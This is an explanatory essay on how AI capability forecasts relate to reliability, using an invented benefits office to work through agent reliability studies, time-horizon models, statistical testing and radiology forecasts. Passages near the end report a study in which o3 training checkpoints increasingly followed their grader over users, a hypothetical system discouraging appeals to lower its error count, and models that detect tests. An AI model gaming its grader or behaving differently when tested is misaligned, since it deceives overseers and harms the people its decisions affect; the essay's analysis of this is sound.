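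Finally, people tend to be too sure of their numbers. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them (Carlini, 2025). A group's median can also hide a lot of disagreement. The LEAP panel's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were low, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of its hard problems by 2030.

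Even with these discounts, the record supports extrapolating current trends for the next year or two. On tasks with clear scoring, people who expected AI to slow down soon have mostly been wrong, and continued rapid progress is the better default. The record gives much less support to forecasts that name a date five or ten years away, or to any claim about when AI will replace a profession.

The accuracy of these forecasts is very little evidence of whether a particular system is reliable, because forecasters were predicting the best score that any model would reach. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%, so the forecast was nearly exact even though the model failed on 59% of the problems. Similarly, even if someone predicted next year's average error rate on benefit claims exactly, a benefits office would still have to find out how often the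 system it bought is wrong about its own claimants.

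## Whether reliability rises with capability

If AI systems become more reliable as they become more capable, a good forecast of capability is also a rough forecast of reliability. It would give an office some idea of how long to wait for a reliable system, though it would not show that the systems on sale today are reliable. The evidence suggests that reliability rises with capability, but unevenly. Newer models fail less often at a given task, but it is still hard to predict which attempts will fail.

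### The Princeton study

The most detailed measurements come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who score their four parts of reliability on twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1.

| Part | What the scores measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up when a tool fails, when data change format and when someone rewords the request |
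| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combination of the two (the Brier score) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is when it does |

The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

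Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, injected faults into a fifth of the tool calls, and changed details such as date formats and field names. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and used another language model to check for broken rules.

The preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months. Accuracy rose steadily in that time, but overall reliability rose only slightly. The final version covers 15 models, the newest from May 2026, and has the same pattern, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. It doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

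Reliability has risen slowly overall, but some parts of it improved much more than others. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Most agents coped well with a failed tool, but some did much worse when a customer phrased the same request differently. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more from run to run.

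#### How outcome consistency works

Suppose the benefits office gives a system the same claim five times, and the system decides it correctly three times. The study scores the outcome consistency of each task with this formula, where p is the share of runs that succeed:

> consistency = (2p − 1)²

A system that makes three correct decisions out of five gets a consistency score of 0.04, and one that makes four gets 0.36. A system that gets all five right scores 1, and so does one that gets all five wrong, because a system that always fails is perfectly consistent.

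Two systems that are each right 60% of the time can get very different scores. A system that is right about the same 60% of claims on every run and wrong about the rest scores 1, while one that is right about each claim in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

High consistency alone is therefore not enough reason to choose an agent. The top-ranked agent in Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* scores 0.72 for overall consistency but is right only 34.7% of the time, while an agent that is right 74.7% of the time scores 0.63.

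The preprint overstated the problem. A statistical mistake in its formula gave a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result, even one with four successes out of five. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. The preprint's outcome consistency scores ran from about 0.30 to 0.75, and the corrected averages across both benchmarks run from 0.55 to 0.87.

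The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get the GAIA answers from an accessible file or from websites that host the benchmark. They blocked access to both before the final tests.

#### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

Two OpenAI models released about four months apart show how each part of reliability changed with a jump in capability. These are their τ-bench results, from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

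| Measure | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1 in 8 successes lost | No loss |
| Runs without a broken rule | 95% | 94% |

GPT-5.5 made about half as many errors as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency hardly changed. Its score of 0.83 means that it got roughly a fifth of the 26 tasks right on some runs and wrong on others. The share was slightly higher for GPT-5.2, but one or two tasks could account for the difference.

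Discrimination is the chance that a random success received a higher confidence rating than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It matters more than calibration to an office that wants to check only the doubtful cases. A system that reports 80% confidence in every decision and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the office find the 20% that are wrong. GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 is an improvement, but well short of what such an office would need.

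The gains in reliability also depend on the kind of work. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5's overall reliability is 0.89 on τ-bench but only 0.79 on GAIA, where it is no more reliable than its predecessor.

#### How small the improvement is

Whether reliability has improved only slightly depends partly on the scale. The least accurate agent on the tracker is right 16.7% of the time and scores 0.69 for overall reliability. The most reliable one is right 74.6% of the time and scores 0.87. The second agent's distance from a perfect score is 70% smaller for accuracy and 58% smaller for reliability, so the two differences are much closer in size than the raw figures suggest. Robustness also started so high that it had little room to rise.

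But the overall score also gives newer models some credit just for being more accurate. It measures predictability with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and result. If an agent reports 90% confidence in every answer, its ratings don't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet it scores 0.59 if it is right half the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time.

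In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. If the trend continued in a straight line, they write, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also concede that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy got high enough, by their estimate 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised high-stakes work. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

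### Why failures become rarer as horizons grow

METR's results are more encouraging. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but the two grew at almost the same pace. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. METR expects the same pace at higher success rates, but it had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

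If all these horizons grow together, a model's failure rate on any fixed task falls steadily. On METR's curve with b = 1, the failure rate on a task of length t, for a model with a 50% horizon of h, is:

> chance of failure = t / (t + h)

A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of all one-hour tasks. With a ten-hour horizon it fails about 9% of them, and with a 100-hour horizon about 1%. Each further tenfold increase in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling. This agrees with the Princeton researchers' expectation that each extra nine of reliability is about as hard as the last. At that pace, a model with a 40-hour horizon today would reach 99.9% on one-hour software tasks in about 17 months and 99.999% in about 41.

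These results are compatible with the low consistency in the Princeton study. As a model improves, the tasks on which it is erratic get harder. An office that gives each new model the same routine claims should see failures decline, but a company that gives each new model the hardest work it can sometimes do will keep getting inconsistent results.

It is much more certain that reliability will rise with capability than when it will reach a given level. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons come from the same fitted curve for each model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. OpenAI's and Google's internal task data suggest far shorter 80% horizons in real work. Flawed requests also limit reliability. If one in 200 contains a wrong figure, greater ability alone won't make a system 99.9% reliable.

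### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the horizons that METR has not measured. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposes that a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more of them. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of task length, success declines like a radioactive substance:

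> chance of success = 2^(−t / T50)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, and T50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. With a half-life of 40 hours, the agent completes 50% of 40-hour tasks, 25% of 80-hour tasks and 12.5% of 120-hour tasks. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

> horizon = T50 × log₂(1/p)

A 40-hour half-life implies horizons of about 13 hours at 80% success, 35 minutes at 99% and 3.5 minutes at 99.9%. The 99% horizon would have to double 6.1 times to reach 40 hours, which would take about 22 months at the current pace. So an employer who needs 99% success on 40-hour tasks would have to wait nearly two years longer than one who can accept 50%.

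The model is too optimistic about short tasks, however. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and METR measured a quarter to a sixth. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve:

> chance of success = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

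With k = 1, this is the half-life model. The best fit for every AI model had k below 1, typically around 0.6, which means that an agent is most likely to fail early in a task and less likely to fail as the task goes on. Such an agent does better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones.

The table compares the half-life model, METR's curve and this flexible curve, starting from the same 40-hour horizon.

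| | Half-life model | METR's curve (b = 1) | Flexible curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Time until the 99% horizon reaches 40 hours | 22 months | 24 months | 37 months |

METR's measured 80% horizons are 7 to 10 hours on this scale, between the last two columns. But those columns differ twelvefold at 99%, and the fits Ord examined differed twentyfold. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the flexible curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Someone who needs 99% success therefore can't tell from a published 50% horizon whether an agent is ready for a ten-minute task.

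Ord also notes that k changed little as models improved. This supports METR's view that the horizons rise together, because with a fixed k the 99% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% one. People in METR's data had an even lower k, about 0.37, so if a person and an AI agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

### Whether the same tasks fail every time

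Ord takes the low k to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape.

Suppose that at every task length, the agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. Yet its average success rate falls from 100% to 75% as task length increases from zero to one hour, and only from 47% to 44% between 10 and 20 hours, because by then it fails nearly all the hard tasks and completes most of the easy ones.

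If an agent's failures are concentrated on certain tasks, a user who can recognise the easy ones can give it quite long tasks. Testing for this requires running each task more than once. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of repeated runs in METR's data, which measured how short a task must be for an agent to have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. That length would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon if the half-life model held with the same half-life for all tasks, and the full horizon if the agent either always or never solved each task. The measured length was in between, about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, which would reduce a 40-hour horizon to roughly 17 hours.

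The pattern varies a lot between kinds of work. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a sceptical essay from June 2026, collects results from benchmarks that count repeated successes:

| Benchmark | Succeeds once | Succeeds every time | If failures were purely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxBench (real tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro) | 78% | 29% (five runs) | 29% |
| τ-bench Banking (customer support, GPT-5.5) | 37% | 21% (four runs) | 2% |

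The last column assumes that every task has the same chance of success on every run. In banking, GPT-5.5 did far better than this assumption predicts, so its successes were concentrated on certain tasks. On TaxBench, the result matches the prediction exactly, which means either that any tax task could fail on any run or that someone calculated the second figure from the first.

Random failures and repeated ones need different remedies. If a system gets each tax calculation right 78% of the time and its errors are random, an accountant could run each calculation five times and accept the majority answer, which would be right about 93% of the time. Rerunning doesn't help with a calculation that the system gets wrong every time, so a person has to do it instead.

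#### Steps inside a longer job

The half-life model also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao tested this with two open reasoning models on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. In each of four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the bigger task's prompt.

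A benchmark in the sceptical essay gives a similar result. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks when it had about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of material and 14.7% when it had 256,000. Both results involve older or smaller models than today's best, and the size of the effect has probably changed. They are still a good reason not to test a system only on short extracts and then give it whole case files.

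### Reliability in ordinary use

Benchmarks usually supply everything the agent needs, but people often leave something out. The essay describes a test that removed necessary information from programming and database tasks, so the agent had to notice the gap and ask a simulated user. Models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, but only 4% to 24% when some was missing. In another test, Claude Fable 5, working in the programming tool Cursor, scored 72.6% for working code but only 29% for secure code. The essay's benchmarks were chosen to make a case, and low scores on hard tests partly reflect limited capability. These two results are more informative than most because each compares good performance under one condition with poor performance under another.

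Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 AI users around the world, in which unreliability was the most common concern.

Voting questions are a simpler test because they are ordinary and have definite answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, as NPR (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

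Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic's models were among the strongest available, so general capability evidently doesn't predict which chatbot is safest to ask about voting. This is probably because voting rules and deadlines change between elections, and a correct answer depends heavily on whether the chatbot looks up the current ones. If Anthropic is right about the safeguards, the same model could be much more reliable in one product than in another. A voter who gets an old deadline from a chatbot can't tell from the answer that it's out of date, and may miss the election.

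### Ability and disposition

A system can be capable of doing what people ask and still do something else. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure this in their reliability scores, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's intentions. Even a perfect reliability score would therefore not be enough to decide whether to trust an agent.

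Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse, because it rewards a model for producing what its grader favors. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

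The result shows that training that makes a model more capable can also make it more inclined to please whoever scores its work. It doesn't show how often the released o3 would act against its users, because the training run included no safety training and the researchers created the conflict themselves. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving outside the laboratory, according to Fortune.

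An ordinary accuracy test can miss this difference because the grader and the user usually want the same thing during the test. Later, they may want different things. If the benefits office judges its system by how few decisions claimants successfully appeal, a more capable system might learn to write refusals that discourage people from appealing. Its measured error rate would then fall while more people went without money they were owed.

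## How much testing reliability takes, and what a record of improvement adds

Ordinary errors are easy to count. If the benefits office's system gets 5% of claims wrong, a trial of 1,000 claims will turn up about 50 mistakes. Severe errors, such as cutting off the only income of a family entitled to it, are much harder to measure. The office might tolerate one such error in 10,000 claims, but a trial of 1,000 would probably contain none even if the true rate were one in 2,000.

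### The rule of three

Suppose the system makes a severe error on any claim with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that it gets through n claims without one is (1 − p)^n. The office wants a trial long enough that a system with an unacceptable p would pass only 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

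> p ≈ 3 / n

According to the *rule of three* in statistics, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the office needs about 30,000 claims without a severe error, which is nearly four months of its work.

The 95% means that a system with a severe error rate of one in 10,000 or worse would pass at most 5% of the time, not that a system that has passed is 95% likely to be good enough. If nearly every system on the market is bad, most of those that pass could be bad too.

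Good systems can also fail the trial. A system that makes one severe error per 20,000 claims, half the rate the office would tolerate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 claims without one. The office could allow for this by lengthening the trial to about 47,000 claims and accepting one severe error, but it should choose the rule beforehand, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass.

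Someone also has to recognise the system's errors. In a silent trial the caseworkers decide every claim anyway, so the office only has to investigate the claims where they and the system disagree. But the caseworkers get 4% of claims wrong, and if the system makes the same mistake on one of those claims, nobody notices.

### How far a car would have to drive

Rarer failures take longer to test for. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies the same formula to automated cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

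That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes nobody dies. The table shows the distances for harder versions and how long the same fleet would take to drive them.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
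| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The last row allows a 5% chance of passing a car that is no better than a human driver, and a 20% chance of failing one that is 20% better. If the cars were only 5% better, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show that their death rate is lower.

In the last row, the fleet has to drive until about 100 people have died, since 11 billion miles at the lower rate produce about that many deaths. The benefits office also needs about 100 failures for the equivalent comparison, but gets them much faster. It needs about 3,100 claims, or less than two weeks' work, to show that a system with a 3.2% error rate beats caseworkers with a 4% rate. The office can learn fairly quickly whether a system makes fewer mistakes overall, but still know very little about its worst mistakes.

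Experience with robotaxis fits these calculations. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 50. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, but even 220 million miles without a death would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's easiest test for deaths. The cars also drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026).

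Results for a single city are weaker still. Waymo estimated in its June 2026 safety update that a typical driver covering the company's 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury. A fleet only as safe as that driver would have no such crashes about 30% of the time. Waymo's statistically significant results for Atlanta are for more common events, such as crashes that set off an airbag.

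### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Some requirements are beyond any practical test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the target for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer:

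> chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. It would need a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of lasting a billion more. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

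An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, but then most of the final confidence comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests a program for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running for a million. The observer has to believe something close to that before the test begins.

Such a belief could come from the developer's record. Suppose all of a developer's previous n products met the standard, and nobody knows anything else about its methods. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next product will meet it as:

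> (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successful products in a row, the estimated chance that the next one will be acceptable is 11/12, or 92%. Those are good odds for many purposes, but they leave a one-in-twelve chance of an unacceptable product. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. The researchers think this assumption often fails for software, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

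Their more practical suggestion is to avoid needing such reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow plants to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they needed separate safety mechanisms as well. The benefits office could similarly continue a family's payments until a caseworker confirms a refusal. If this prevents nine in ten severe errors from taking effect, the system itself can make one severe error per 1,000 claims. Showing that it meets that rate takes only about 3,000 claims without a severe error. The office would still need evidence that the safeguard works that well.

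### Reliability growth models

Engineers have long tried to predict a program's reliability from its history of repairs. Programmers run it until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the times between failures and extends the curve to estimate the program's current and future reliability. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) shows 18 such models from one 1987 book, and its author thinks the search for a good general model is unfinished.

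The models usually predict diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers fix those early, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew by a factor of nearly twelve. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

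Most growth models assume that every fix works and introduces no new fault, or that occasional bad fixes average out. These assumptions may be good enough for predicting a long-run trend, but someone deciding whether to use the latest version needs to know whether the latest fix made it worse. Littlewood and Strigini report that for some large programs, a late fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

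The assumption is even less safe for AI, because a supplier often retrains or replaces the whole model instead of correcting one fault. The new model may make half as many errors overall and still fail on claims the old one handled correctly.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) fitted the models to 51 months of data on when human drivers took over from Waymo's automated cars, known as *disengagements*. It found the models potentially valuable for planning tests. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), explains that the models can't establish that a car is safe, because an update could greatly increase the failure rate and the prediction would stay the same until the next failure.

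Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, because they depend on the driver. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more, pay less attention and sometimes fail to intervene when necessary. A benefits office that tracks how often caseworkers overrule its system could have the same problem, since the rate may fall because the system has improved or because the caseworkers have stopped reading the files.

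### When the new version is probably better

A supplier may have good reasons, beyond the trend, to think that a new version is an improvement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses *conservative Bayesian inference* to calculate how much this belief should add to confidence in the new version's reliability. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates them all after each test, but hardly anyone can justify so many starting probabilities. The conservative method requires only a few beliefs from the assessor and calculates the worst result compatible with them.

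Suppose the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 uses, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. That leaves a 10% chance that the new system is worse, in which case it could fail every time, so the worst-case expected failure rate is about 10%, a hundred times the old rate. Successful tests soon rule out a system that bad. In a similar example that starts at 11%, the worst case falls to 0.5% after ten successful runs and to about 0.1% after 1,000. But it never falls below the old system's one in 1,000, because the new system may be only as good as the old one.

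If the assessor knows more about the old system, believing that the new one is an improvement can shorten testing, but only if the belief is strong enough. In one example, an assessor who is 90% confident of an improvement needs 100,000 failure-free runs to support the same failure rate that the classical method supports after 40,394. In another, an assessor who is certain of an improvement needs 100,000 runs, compared with 175,000 under the classical method. These comparisons are rough because the conservative method gives an expected rate, while the classical method gives an upper bound.

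Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using people's beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, even if the new system is certainly no worse. This shortcut looks cautious, but it becomes too optimistic once testing begins.

The benefits office shows why. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system makes a severe error once in 20,000 claims, and a 10% chance that it makes one in 100. If the office assumes the same odds for the new system, 1,000 claims without a severe error all but rule out the one-in-100 rate. But the supplier may have improved a one-in-100 system into a one-in-1,000 system, whose faults are harder to find because it would pass the same trial 37% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the office has this one-in-1,000 system would still be about 4%.

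#### Automated cars again

Zhao and colleagues apply the conservative method to Kalra and Paddock's easiest test. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the manufacturer has met its goal of making the car 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, it takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

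Zhao and colleagues then suppose that the company updates the car's software after it has driven the 69 million miles. How much farther the car must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

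One percentage point of doubt therefore requires more than a quarter as much testing as the original test. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, despite the old one's good record. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version was 100 times safer than a human, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

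### What the trend is worth to the benefits office

Suppose the trend over earlier versions gives the office 90% confidence that the new version makes a severe error once in 20,000 claims. The other 10% is for a bad update that makes one in 1,000. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how likely it is to produce n claims without a severe error:

> chance of a bad update = (0.1 × 0.999^n) / (0.1 × 0.999^n + 0.9 × 0.99995^n)

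| Failure-free claims | Chance of a bad update | Expected severe errors in 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14.5 |
| 500 | 6.5% | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 8.9 |
| 2,500 | 1.0% | 6.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5.1 |

Just over 2,500 failure-free claims bring the chance of a bad update below 1%. If the office had no trend and gave the two possibilities even odds, it would need about 4,800. The trend cuts the testing needed by nearly half. But an office that relies on the trend alone should expect 14.5 severe errors a year, ten of them from the one-in-ten chance of a bad update.

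If a single severe error occurs in the first 2,500 claims, the chance of a bad update is about 17%, higher than before the trial began. The result also depends on whether the record justifies the office's 90% confidence. If it justifies only 70%, the office needs about 3,900 failure-free claims. Zhao and colleagues accept that a growth model could supply the starting belief, but they point out that people have rarely checked whether such models' high-confidence predictions are right as often as they should be.

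The office's biggest simplification was to allow only two possible rates. A rate of one in 1,000 is fairly easy to detect, but a rate just above the tolerable limit of one in 10,000 is not. If the remaining 10% could be any rate worse than one in 20,000, the conservative method requires assuming the rate that is hardest to detect.

| Confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | Rule of three and its 99% equivalent | Conservative method, with the trend |
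|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30,000 claims | 15,000 claims |
| 99% | 46,000 claims | 48,000 claims |

Confidence has a different meaning in each method, so small differences between their results don't matter. The trend gives the office 90% confidence in the new version before the trial. Roughly, that halves the trial if the office will accept a 5% chance of being wrong, but saves nothing if it will accept only 1%.

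### What breaks the calculation

All these figures assume that the system and its use stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini making this point about the RAND calculation. But suppliers update their models, and according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software. At 100,000 claims a year, a live trial of 30,000 takes 3.6 months, so if the supplier replaces the model every three months, the office will never finish a trial on a single version.

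The office has an advantage over a car company, because it can run a new version on 30,000 stored claims overnight. This is a good way to catch updates that break something, if the office knows the right answers. But new claims gradually stop resembling the stored ones.

Inputs can change even if the system does not. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance component that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket's flight path produced values that the old software couldn't handle, and the first Ariane 5 was lost less than a minute after launch in 1996. At the benefits office, a new law or a recession could similarly bring in kinds of claims that were rare during the trial.

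A long trial may contain very little evidence about rare claims. If 1% of claimants send documents in a foreign language, a trial of 30,000 claims will include about 300 like this. If all 300 are handled without a severe error, we can conclude only, by the rule of three, that the severe error rate for this group is below one in 100. If these claims grew to a tenth of the total, they alone could cause up to one severe error per 1,000 claims overall.

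The formula also treats every claim as a separate piece of evidence. If the 30,000 claims are 3,000 sets of ten near-identical claims, the system may get each set entirely right or entirely wrong. The trial then provides little more evidence than 3,000 claims would, and the upper bound is closer to one in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this kind of dependence by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown.

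Correlated failures also make a second AI system less useful as a checker. Suppose 2% of claims are hard, and two systems each get half of these wrong and everything else right. Each has an error rate of 1%. If their errors were independent across all claims, both would be wrong on one claim in 10,000. But all their errors fall on the hard claims, so even if the errors are independent within that group, both are wrong on one claim in 200. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

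Finally, a system may behave differently during testing. Conventional software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some AI models can also distinguish tests from real use. If there is a 2% chance that the office's system makes one severe error in 20,000 claims during tests but one in 1,000 afterwards, a longer trial can't reduce that 2%, because such a system passes exactly as often as one that keeps the lower error rate after testing.

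A silent trial on live claims helps because the system receives the same files as it would in real use. It works less well for an agent that can detect whether its letters go out or its payments arrive. The office therefore has to keep checking after it starts to rely on the system, though this has limits too. If caseworkers recheck a random 5% of decisions, the system will have made 20 severe errors, on average, by the time they find the first.

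## What happened when organisations acted on the forecast

Real organisations have faced the same choice as the invented benefits office. In radiology, driving and office work, people forecast that AI would soon do the job, and organisations had to decide how to respond before any system had shown it could do it.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* gives his timeline as five to ten years.

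Hinton had good evidence for part of this. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognising objects in photographs, and finding a tumour on a scan looks like a similar task. But no hospital had tried replacing its radiologists with such a system. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk, notes that the prediction about diagnosis fell within Hinton's expertise, while the advice about training depended on many things outside it.

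In an essay, Deena Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that work and nothing else changed, the same staff could handle 56% more scans (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than 56%.

Radiology training programmes mostly continued. According to Mousa, American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and that demand was growing fast. CNN cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations.

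Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks he was right about the direction, because AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". A Mayo Clinic radiologist, for example, helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

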